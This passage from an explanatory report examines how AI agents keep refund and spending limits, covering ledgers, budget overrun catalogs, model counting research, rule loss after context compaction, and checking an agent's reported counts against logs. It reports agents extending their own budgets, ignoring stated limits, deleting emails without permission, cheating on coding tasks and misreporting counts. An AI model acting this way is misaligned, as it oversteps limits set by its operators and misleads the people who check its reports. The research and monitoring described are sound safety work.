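| Available | An agent may still use the unit |
| In transit | One agent has given it up and another has not yet accepted it |
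| Reserved | An agent has set it aside but has not sent the payment request |
| Uncertain | The request may have reached the payment system, and the result is unknown |
| Spent | The payment system has confirmed the refund |
| Written off | Nobody could establish the result, and the company has given up the unit |

At every moment,

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

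In the example, two units start as available. B's payment moves one to spent. A's unit moves from available to reserved and then to uncertain. When the reply fails to arrive, A's unit stays uncertain, so the total is still 1 uncertain + 1 spent = 2. If B asks to pay again, no unit is available and the software refuses. When A's payment goes through, its unit moves to spent, and the grant of two units has covered two payments.

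As with a single monitor, the software must count the unit against the limit before it sends the request. This order ensures that every payment is counted, although a crash can leave a unit blocked when no payment was made.

An uncertain unit can become available again only if the payment system confirms that it never accepted the request and will refuse the request if it arrives later. Blocking late requests alone is not enough, because the system may have accepted the request before the block and still be processing it.

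Some payment systems cannot give such a confirmation, so the unit may stay uncertain or be written off. With a limit of two, one unresolved request takes away half the allowance. That may be acceptable if the company wants to cap its losses, but customers with valid claims could be refused because of a network fault.

The equation covers only the company's records. It would still balance if an agent paid a refund through a channel the software does not control, or if one request produced two payments. Zhu and Wang therefore also prove that every payment corresponds to exactly one charged request. Their proof assumes that all payments pass through a gateway that enforces the rules and reports outcomes accurately.

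A search of all 16,592 reachable states in a small model with two units and two agents found no violation of the rules. When a timeout could release a unit, the search found a sequence of at most five steps that broke them. A prototype also stayed within its limit in ten test runs, during which running processes were killed nine times. The prototype did not include transfers between separate databases, so those runs did not test that part of the design.

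### A catalog of overruns

Khan collected public reports of agents that spent more than their users intended. In one, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days because the software compacted the conversation in a loop.

Khan started with agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars. A project qualified if it offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs, which gave 21 projects. Khan then searched their reports from 2023 to 2026 for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, 110 stayed in the catalog:

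- 63 confirmed overruns;
- 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or faulty budget control;
- 14 requests for such a control;
- 5 borderline cases.

The catalog shows that overruns happen repeatedly in projects with different developers, but not how common they are, because Khan selected projects partly for signs of overruns and then searched for more. It also does not count runs that stayed within budget, and leaves out private incidents and closed products. In a separate sample of 20 popular projects, Khan found likely cases in 12, but that is a share of projects, not runs, and only one person classified the reports.

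A second person classified the main catalog independently. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two reached 0.84 on labels such as "fixed bug" and "feature request". These labels do not correspond exactly to the four groups above, so the score does not directly confirm the figure of 63. Agreement on the causes was only 0.44, so the count of 11 cases that Khan attributes to agents splitting up work is rough.

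Khan then built a small version of this last problem. Three sub-agents called a language model at the same time under one limit. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, but the software had estimated 31 beforehand.

| Method | Limit | Calls made | Units spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
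| Fixed shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Fixed shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, the software checked the counter before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three sub-agents passed the check before the software recorded any cost. With the lock, only one sub-agent at a time could check the counter and reserve its 31 units. A second reservation would have brought the total to 62, so the software rejected it. Another locked counter, written in Rust and tested with cheaper calls, also never exceeded its limit.

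Khan designed the test to produce this conflict and turned off the model's random variation, so the 30 runs were nearly identical. They show how the failure works but give little evidence of how often it happens. The same unlocked code stays within budget when the limit is 69 or more, so a developer who tests with a generous limit could miss the fault.

Each call used 23 units, so the limit of 60 was enough for two calls, but neither safe method allowed two. The locked counter would have allowed a second call if the refused sub-agents had waited, because 37 units remained after the first call and a reservation took 31. Fixed shares would not have allowed any calls even with perfect estimates, because each share was only 20 units.

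### Costs known only afterwards

Unlike the amount of a refund, the cost of a call to a language model isn't known in advance, because it depends partly on how much the model writes. Software that checks the cost only after each call can exceed the limit by the cost of one call, and by more if several agents are waiting for replies. In another of Khan's tests, two tools that worked this way exceeded the limit in all 30 runs.

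The alternative is to reserve the most a call could cost and return the difference afterwards. Khan compared three ways to estimate that amount:

| Estimate | Amount reserved compared with actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| From the length of the request, with a fixed margin | 2.5 times (median), 6.2 times (mean) | Almost none |
| The same, with a margin that adapts to earlier calls | 2.1 times (median) | Almost none |
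| From the provider's own count of the text | 1.0 to 1.1 times | About 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

Reserving too much for each call makes agents stop early. In a test with 40 tasks and a $0.05 limit, an agent completed 22 calls and the software refused the other 18. The completed calls cost $0.0404, so almost a fifth of the budget went unused. The average call cost about $0.0018, but the software reserved about 5.6 times the actual cost, or roughly $0.0104, which was more than the $0.0096 left.

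The problem is worse for models that reason at length before they answer. Providers charge for the hidden reasoning, which Khan reports can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. Reservations for such calls were 12 to 40 times the actual cost. Limiting the length of the reasoning, where the provider allows it, makes a smaller reservation safe.

Talluri and colleagues avoid the question in their proof by assuming that every tool call has a known, fixed cost. If costs vary at random, they guarantee only that the average stays within the budget.

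Returning the difference also depends on the provider reporting the full cost. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half the true cost, and 666 went over the limit, by an average of 13.9%. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Correcting the count against the true bill after every third call reduced the number of sessions over the limit to 593 and the average excess to 22.9%.

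## How language models represent and state a count

Monitors and ledgers keep the count in ordinary software. An agent without a monitor or ledger has to work out from the text in its context how many unverified refunds it has issued. Nearly all current language models do this with a transformer, a type of neural network.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates a token's activations using those of earlier tokens, weighting some more heavily than others. The output layer then scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

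To count its unverified refunds, the model must recognize each one, combine them across the context, and produce the right digit. Combining them is awkward because a transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a token cannot use a total that is still being computed at the previous token in the same layer. As Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, each time a running count is passed on, it takes another layer. A model with 36 layers could not pass a count through a hundred refunds this way. It can instead gather them all at once with attention, or write intermediate totals as text and read them back.

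### A readable count and a wrong answer

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict a known quantity. If it works on new prompts, simple arithmetic can extract that quantity from the activations. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) fitted probes to open models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. The models read short passages and answered questions such as how many cats the passage mentioned, with dogs and other animals as distractions. The probes explained over 99% of the variation in the true count, but the models usually answered wrongly.

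Garcia attributes this to the output layer, which has a row of weights for each token and scores the token by how well the final activations line up with that row. The direction that carried the count was nearly at right angles to the rows for the digits. Their average cosine, which would be 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, was at most 0.032 in any layer. The small value is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in so many dimensions are also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.013. The direction for the token the model was about to produce is a better comparison, and it had a cosine of 0.115.

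Garcia then tried two repairs on Qwen3-8B. The first retrained only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9. The second left those rows unchanged and added small trainable adjustments to the attention layers.

| Method | Correct when only digits are allowed | Correct in free generation |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Probe supplies the answer | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 0.0% |
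| Attention layers adjusted | 96.0% | 83.1% |

Retraining the digit rows helped the model choose among digits but did not make it answer with one. In free generation, it tended to start with words, such as a remark that it needed to count. When software restricted the output to digits, the model was right 59.2% of the time. Retraining worked much better for small counts, with 92.3% correct when the answer was 1 and 30.6% when it was 7.

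Adjusting the attention layers also fixed free generation, but this does not show that the angle was the whole problem. In a separate comparison with one run of each type, adjusting only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, gave 96.0% correct answers, compared with 63.5% from adjusting attention. Yet after the feed-forward adjustment, the output layer on its own still ranked the correct digit only about 3,400th. Training on counting examples can evidently improve the answers without the realignment that Garcia emphasizes.

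The 7.2% also depends heavily on the prompt's wording and format. With varied, natural wording and the model's usual chat format, the unmodified Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the probe. This gap is far smaller than the one with the artificial prompts.

### Different models make different errors

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Several Qwen models and the larger Gemma model often gave a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. OLMo tended to answer with one of a few mid-range numbers, and Llama usually undercounted. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of eleven.

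All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the common explanation that counting errors come from the way models split words into tokens.

When the models were wrong, a probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, which fits Garcia's finding. Reversing and shrinking the output of one late layer corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma. When applied to all lists in one Qwen model, the same change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies counting letters within words, likewise found that correct counts formed early and later layers suppressed them. Increasing model size from 2 to 9 billion parameters did not help.

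In other cases the internal count is itself unclear. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered records through long passages and asked how many there were. When Qwen3-8B had to answer directly, its activations after each of ten records identified the record's place in the sequence only 46% of the time.

A probe that seems accurate can still get the exact count wrong. If true counts are spread evenly from 1 to 10, a probe that explains 91% of the variation has a typical error of nearly 0.9, so its estimate often rounds to the wrong number. At 99%, the typical error is below 0.3.

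A probe may also fail outside the range it was fitted on. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted one to lists of 3 to 10 items, and it predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 items. A probe fitted only to quiet shifts could likewise undercount during busy ones.

### Why high counts crowd together

Direct answers quickly become less accurate as the count rises. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, Shan and colleagues found that median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. They also found that, in longer passages, the average activations for neighboring high counts lay closer together than those for neighboring low counts, so the same amount of noise made neighboring high counts easier to confuse.

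Shaffy and colleagues show mathematically how attention can cause this. Attention weights must add up to one, so attention takes an average and not a sum. In their one-layer model, *n* identical items move the result a fraction

*n* / (*n* + γ)

of the way between two fixed points, where γ is the weight on an end marker relative to one item. With γ = 10, going from one item to two moves the result by 0.076, while going from 20 to 21 moves it by only 0.011. To produce a number from such small steps, the readout has to magnify them, which requires larger weights as the maximum length grows.

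Another design in the paper gives every possible count its own output vector. This is closer to a language model, which has a separate output row for each digit. The design does not need growing weights, but the right count's margin over the other counts still shrinks as the range grows. The one-layer model lacks most parts of a real transformer, so the formula explains the crowding but does not predict where a particular model will fail.

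A limit of two is at the easy end of this scale, since the steps from zero to three are the largest.

### Tracking something coarser than the true state

A network trained to follow a sequence may not learn every distinction the task requires. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of up to 100 moves. In one task, each move rearranged four objects, and the network had to give the current arrangement out of twelve possible ones, which fall into three classes of four. From the 17th move on, the network gave the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact arrangement only 24.98% of the time, about what random guessing among the four arrangements in the class would produce.

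The same type of network was 99.26% correct on a task equivalent to counting around an eight-hour clock. The final hour depends only on how often each move occurred, while the final arrangement of the objects also depends on their order. Once the sequences were too long for the networks to track exactly, shuffling the earlier moves barely changed their predictions, so the networks had mostly lost information about the order.

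In terms of the refund automaton, such a network merges states that the rule needs to keep separate. It could still keep a count, but it might lose the information needed for a rule such as "approval before deletion". Large language models may learn differently from these small networks, which had about 3 million parameters and trained on one task. Still, a test of an ordering rule should include histories with the same events in different orders.

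### Tests on frontier models

Outside researchers can rarely read the activations of the leading commercial models, but they can test their answers. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, without tools. They measured the length up to which each model gave the exact number more often than not:

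| Model | Longest sequence it usually counted exactly |
|---|---|
| Median of all measurements | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 96 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning (the best) | 627 |

The list does not include GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622 with reasoning, while Opus 4.7 reached 156. Formatting also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs did.

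Identical letters are an unusual test because nothing distinguishes one from the next. If a model writes "40 so far", it cannot easily find the 40th letter again. This may explain why reasoning did not help. Across the 77 models that Dai and Fan tested both with and without reasoning, the median change was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as much text.

Refunds have order numbers, names and times, so a model can find its place among them. Dai and Fan gave three models a starting number and a list of changes to add or subtract. Two of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5, were still reliable at 320 changes, and the third, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was reliable up to 276. But a log also contains many irrelevant entries. In six open models, mixing other items among the ones to be counted reduced the accuracy of direct answers to between 10% and 48%, even at counts well below each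 model's usual limit.

### Written tallies and code

Written reasoning helps when a model can tell the items apart. In Shan and colleagues' tests, it raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. The model listed the records, and before each new item its attention concentrated on the next record in the passage. In the tests with ten records, activations after each listed item identified that item's number 98% of the time, compared with 46% for direct answers. In Ait Hou and colleagues' tests, listing the items before counting raised three models' accuracy to at least 97%. Asking for the count as a tool argument, without a list, did not help.

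A model can make an error on each item in such a list, and it is more likely to miss items in longer contexts. With five records in 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised one Gemma 4 model's score from 43.3% to 93.3%, but raised a smaller one's only from 33.3% to 43.3%.

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) used a test closer to the way an agent's history builds up. They showed seven models one letter per turn, usually 40 in all, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. When the models answered directly, their accuracy was about chance and their answers depended mostly on the last few letters. When they reasoned first, they gave nearly equal weight to every letter, but they wrote more text as the sequence grew because they went back and recounted. Feedback did not teach the models to count without reasoning, and over ten games in one conversation their direct answers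 became less accurate and more confident.

A refund agent that answers directly could likewise overlook a refund from the start of its shift. It could recount the log before every decision, which takes more computation as the log grows, or write the new total after each refund. With a running total, it only has to read the last figure and add one if the new refund is unverified. However, a mistake stays in the total until someone recounts, and compaction may drop the latest figure.

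A written count also doesn't prove that the model counted. Dai and Fan examined 697 wrong answers that included reasoning, and in 434 of them the final number did not follow from that reasoning. Some models stated a number before counting anything, then wrote checks that agreed with it.

With code, the model doesn't have to do the combining or turn activations into a digit. A short program can go through the log, count the refunds with no completed check, and print the result. The program should read the stored log directly, because models can make mistakes when they copy long sequences. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence into a tool call, the copies were exact only up to 420 items for one model and 448 for the other. In longer copies, whole blocks were missing or repeated. The agent still has to run the program before it pays, and the program has to identify unverified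 refunds correctly.

### From test lists to a shift's log

In most of these tests, the items to count are easy to recognize. A model can identify a mention of a cat or a record with a fixed format from the wording alone, but to identify an unverified refund, it must determine whether the agent completed a check for the same order, perhaps many messages earlier. A model that can count to 300 may therefore still miscount two unverified refunds.

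In the tests, the model is also asked for the count. During a shift, the agent has to recall it without being asked when a customer requests money. Even if a probe can read the count at that moment, the count may not affect the agent's decision.

None of these experiments had a model count its own acts. Even in Xue and colleagues' conversations, the user supplied the letters to be counted. An agent's refunds appear in its context as tool calls, alongside its plans, failed attempts and remarks about them. The agent could count a refund that it planned but never paid, or count one refund twice because it mentioned that refund again later.

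Dai and Fan offer some indirect evidence that counting matters for longer work. Among 24 models, those that counted further also tended to complete longer tasks, as measured by the research organization METR, even after adjusting for general ability. But they found this correlation by comparing counting with 66 benchmarks, and it does not show that better counting improves performance on long tasks.

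## How well language-model agents keep to limits in long tasks

An agent may exceed its refund limit during a long task even if it can count its refunds when asked. Available tests cover limits on tool calls and spending, prohibitions that must last a whole conversation, and what happens when a summary replaces the agent's history.

### Several limits at once

In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 tasks that required tools, each with about seven types of constraint on average. Every task limited resources, such as the total number of tool calls or the number of calls to one tool. Other constraints covered the order of calls, the inputs to each tool, and the length, format and content of the final answer. A monitor checked every step, ignored calls over the limit and sent the model a description of its errors.

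The strict score counts a task only if the model solved it without any violations. The lenient score also counts tasks in which the model corrected its violations after the monitor's feedback.

| Model, with reasoning | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 21.3% |

No model reached 20% on the strict score, partly because the tasks were hard and the score also required every part to be answered correctly. The share of runs with at least one violation measures how well models kept to limits more directly. It was over 50% for every model and 86.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

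GPT-5.2 broke fewer constraints than Claude Opus 4.6 but often failed to recover when it did break one. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, the highest rate of the nine models, while OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. Whether avoiding violations or recovering from them matters more for a refund agent depends on the software around it. If a monitor blocks the third unverified refund, an agent that responds well to the refusal can still settle the complaint. Without a monitor, the agent has to avoid the violation because the refund pays out before it can recover.

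Models broke the limit on total tool calls more often than any other resource limit. Ye and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training rewards models for eventually completing a task through trial and error, so they learn to disregard the number of calls. When GPT-5.1 reasoned first, it kept to limits on particular tools more often but broke the limit on total calls more often, perhaps because the extra reasoning led it to try more things. A limit on unverified refunds is closer to a limit on one tool, so the results for total calls may overstate how hard it is to keep.

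All nine models have since been superseded, and the results for later models are less direct. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on following instructions over several turns. On average, 33.5% of the models solved a task with one constraint, 21.7% a task with two and 13.7% a task with three. Every model did slightly better on tasks with several constraints than it would have if it had failed each constraint independently, so failures tended to occur together.

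In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), agents failed 3,725 of 20,408 episodes. Half of the failures came from exceeding the episode's budget or call limit, and only 5.5% from reaching a wrong conclusion. But in nearly 900 failures, the task needed 30 calls and the agent ran out of its 128,000 tokens. The budget may have been too small for those tasks, rather than carelessly used.

### Forecasting the rest of a task

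An agent can keep to a budget more easily if it can estimate how much the rest of its task will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models. The researchers first recorded each agent doing a task with no limit. Then they replayed the record up to each turn, told the same model how much it had used, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare that it could not finish within the budget. Since the software supplied the amount already used, the test measures how well a model forecasts its use but not whether it can keep track of it.

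The tasks were solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, searching for facts, repairing software, and managing a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources they still needed to finish more often than they overestimated them. On a given task, the weaker models were more optimistic.

The models were also late to predict failure. On runs that went on to fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the change in their predictions came in the last fifth of the run. Still, stopping each run at its first prediction of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

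In the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with those of a formula that assumed spending would continue at its average rate so far. The models usually forecast the use of storage space more accurately, but the formula was often just as accurate for money.

Training improved the models' yes-or-no judgments of whether a run could succeed more than it improved their estimated ranges for remaining resource use. On Sokoban, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's yes-or-no judgments rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on examples. The share of its ranges that contained the true value rose from 10.5% to 47% after further training with rewards. Training with rewards but no examples failed because the model either answered "impossible" every time or gave answers in an invalid format. Two other small models reached 73% and 79% accuracy on the yes-or-no judgment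 in Sokoban after training, but none of their ranges contained the true value. Training on one task also transferred poorly to another.

A refund agent with the same optimism could use its allowance too early. If it has one unverified refund left and three requests to come, it might grant the first weak claim because it doesn't expect a better one.

### Coding agents that could see their budget

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes experiments in which the agent could see its spending while it worked. The main agent, GPT-5.4, had 50,000 tokens for each software repair. A counter in the prompt showed how many remained, with a warning that the task would fail if the agent exceeded the limit. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that spending controls belong outside the agent.

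Across more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget, and spending, success rates and the number of turns hardly changed. Grading the agents on how few tokens they used made no visible difference. Ramp then added a tool for requesting more budget, but the agents never used it in over 5,000 turns. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained with penalties for overspending did adapt to a stated budget, so the problem may be a lack of suitable training.

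When the agent reached its budget limit, Ramp then made it choose between stopping and extending its own budget. The agent approved an extension 97% of the time when approval was the default. Presenting both options neutrally in the prompt lowered this to 79%.

Giving the decision to a separate model did not solve the problem. Six models judged whether to grant more budget to 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with it. They were right 49% to 67% of the time when given a description of the work so far. All six were right every time when told each run's chance of success, so their errors came from misjudging the work rather than from the arithmetic. Misleading advice from a supposed colleague lowered their accuracy to between 6% and 52%. Ramp writes that four of the six approved almost every run, but its accuracy figures imply that each model approved only 53% to 59% of them.

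### Prohibitions in long conversations

An agent may also follow a rule early in a conversation and break it later. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model investigated a simulated fault in a web application. At the second turn, it read a file with eight formatting rules, three that required something in every reply and five that forbade something. After 5 to 25 turns, it had to write a detailed report that tested all eight rules.

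Gamage's headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with positive instructions held at 100%. Those figures come from one prohibition and one positive instruction in one model, Mistral Large 3. Its results for most of the rules were:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
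| End with a set marker | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never write "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Compliance with two of the prohibitions fell substantially, while compliance with the other three held up fairly well. Each rule has results from only four models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also left out the required closing marker in more than half of its reports at every length. Gemma 4 broke no rule at any length in this version of the test. The results therefore show that compliance with some prohibitions declines in some models, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

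Gamage's main explanation is that the model attends less to the rule as other text accumulates. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 irrelevant tools, about 10,000 tokens, Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50%. But at turn 10, compliance was 53% with or without the added descriptions.

Another explanation is that the model copies its own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number adds an example for later replies to follow. Because obeying a ban on bullet points adds no such example, a single lapse can give the model a bulleted reply to copy with no example of compliance to offset it. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions every few turns and states that this restores compliance, but none of the three versions of the experiment includes reminders.

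Agents may follow positive instructions less reliably when the instructions apply only once. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on procedures from written manuals, and in 76% of the failed checks, the agent left out a required tool call or step. That share depends partly on how many of the checks required a call. Still, a duty to notify the fraud team after an unverified refund is more like these steps than like an instruction to include a number in every reply.

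A model can also break a rule that it still remembers. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) measured how often seven models did so when users pressed them to develop an idea further. The rates ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 with one language model as judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with another, so the exact figures are unreliable.

### Correct decisions as precedents

Suppose an agent correctly pays a refund above the usual limit because a manager has approved it. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this payment makes the agent more likely to pay a similar refund a few requests later without approval.

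They tested 13 open models small enough to run on one graphics processor. Each model worked through ten items, such as refunds to approve or files to delete. The seventh item was always forbidden. The third was either an ordinary item or one that resembled the seventh but whose restriction someone had lifted. The rest of the queue stayed the same. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did not act on the forbidden item:

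| Model | After an ordinary item | After a permitted look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 98.9% |

The share fell in all 13 models, although in two the drop could be due to chance. In these tests, the models did not reason before acting, and they had to infer the rule from each item's record because the prompt did not state it. But in a customer-service benchmark where the prompt stated the rule and the models reasoned first, all four models tested showed the same pattern.

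When Tian and colleagues edited the history to show that the model had skipped the permitted look-alike, the model became more likely to skip the forbidden item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. In the refund task, violations also became more common as the amount of the earlier refund approached that of the forbidden one. The models seem to have carried over their earlier decision without checking whether the new item had permission. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested this way.

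Tian and colleagues also trained eleven of the models on the decisions of Qwen3.8-27B, which was among the least affected, using queues that contained both a forbidden item and a permitted look-alike. The trained models avoided the violation in nearly every run on new queues of the same kinds and still acted on the permitted items.

A limit of two unverified refunds creates precedents of this kind by design. The first two refunds are allowed, and the third, which is prohibited, can look exactly like them. Tian and colleagues tested restrictions on single items rather than limits on counts, so the size of the effect for a limit like this is unknown. The corresponding remedy would be to write "two of two used" beside each request, but Ramp's agents ignored a similar counter.

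### How summaries lose rules

Compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary, usually when the history has nearly filled the model's context window, the most text the model can read at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the model no longer receives whatever the summary leaves out. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect an error from the summary alone.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, lists several popular ones that do this automatically, including OpenHands and Codex CLI. One of them, Gemini CLI, also has the model check afterwards whether important information is missing.

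Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait, and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

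*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine kinds of rule. No agent broke a rule while the full history was visible, but after the history was compacted into a summary, agents broke rules in 30% of runs. A closer check of 81 compacted runs found no violations in the 18 where the summary kept the rule, and violations in 40% of the other 63. Agents that had never received the rule broke it at a similar rate, 47%.

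The model that writes the summary can affect rule-breaking more than the model that acts on it. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4. Cutting the allowed summary length from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%. Violations rose most for company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, with an increase of 50 percentage points. For acts that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, the average rise was 6 points.

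*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models on programming tasks that take hours. The instructions included three rules against cheating, and the software explicitly asked for summaries of the work to keep constraints. On average, the first summary still left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two, because each new summary builds on the last. The models differed widely. Averaged over all their summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 of the three rules and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5. However, the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules cannot explain why they began.

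Estimates of how many instructions are lost in summaries vary greatly. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of the instructions they had inserted into long histories, while Salle and colleagues found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of the users' constraints. Much of the difference probably arises because Wang and colleagues added their instructions to unrelated conversations, often stitched together from many sources, whereas many of the constraints in the real sessions described the product itself. Summaries dropped 6% of those descriptions, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone, and a limit on refunds belongs with the last two groups.

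A missing rule does not always lead to a violation. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that rules often disappeared or became weaker when the software stored them as ordinary conversation, but the agents proposed no unsafe action in 90 behavioral tests. Whether an agent proposes one presumably depends on how much reason the task gives it to take the forbidden action.

### Restating and pinning the rule

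The simplest remedy is to state the rule again after compaction. Another is to pin it, which means storing it separately and inserting its exact words after every summary. The table gives the share of runs with a violation:

| Test | Full history | After compaction | With the rule put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, rule restated once | 0% | 30% | 13% |
| Chen, rule pinned | 0% | 30% | 0% |

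The two tests used different models and tasks, so the last column does not prove that pinning is better than restating. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which conflicted with the restated rule.

Chen's pinned rules took only about 47 tokens each, and agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. Placing the rule in the system message, which many frameworks do not compact, also prevented the rise in violations. That works for rules the company writes in advance, but not for rules a customer or colleague adds while the agent is working. To handle these, Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions, and the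 models then complied in 93% to 96% of test questions.

Having many pinned rules can take up too much space. Santos-Grueiro recommends that the software check before each step that all the applicable rules fit, and stop rather than shorten them if they do not.

### Losing the tally

A summary can also keep the rule but lose the count. Suppose the refund agent has already paid two unverified refunds when its history is compacted. The summary includes "at most two unverified refunds per shift" and the open complaints, but not the two payments. The agent may then pay two more before refusing the next. Anyone who reads only the conversation after the summary will think the agent followed its rule. If the count is lost at every compaction, a shift with three compactions could have eight unverified refunds.

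Pinning the rule would not prevent this, because the rule's text stays the same while the count changes. After each compaction, the software would have to insert the current count from the log or a ledger outside the model.

None of these compaction studies tests a rule that requires the agent to keep a count or running total. One of Chen's rules forbids any purchase above $100, so an agent can check each purchase on its own. The email rule in Wang and colleagues' test depends only on whether the user has given permission. Salle and colleagues' three rules against cheating also require no counting.

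The closest evidence is an earlier result, cited by Salle and colleagues, in which an agent that compacted its history scored 70.5 on a search benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input. A count of refunds also depends on every relevant entry, but it should be much easier to preserve because a summary only has to carry forward one number.

Salle and colleagues also found that compaction hardly affected the programming scores of the two newer models whose histories it often replaced. They attribute this to the files on disk, which agents can reread after a summary. A refund agent with access to the payment log could similarly recover its count if it checked the log before issuing a refund.

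## Comparing an agent's report with its log

A refund agent that loses its count during a shift may also report the wrong number at the end. Someone who reads only the report would not notice the error, but a company that keeps a log can compare the reported count with the recorded one.

### Checking a reported count

Suppose the agent ends its shift with the message "I settled 14 complaints and issued two unverified refunds". The company can check the second number in four steps:

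1. Define the event. Here it is a successful payment for an order with no completed check.
2. Count these events in the log. Suppose there are three.
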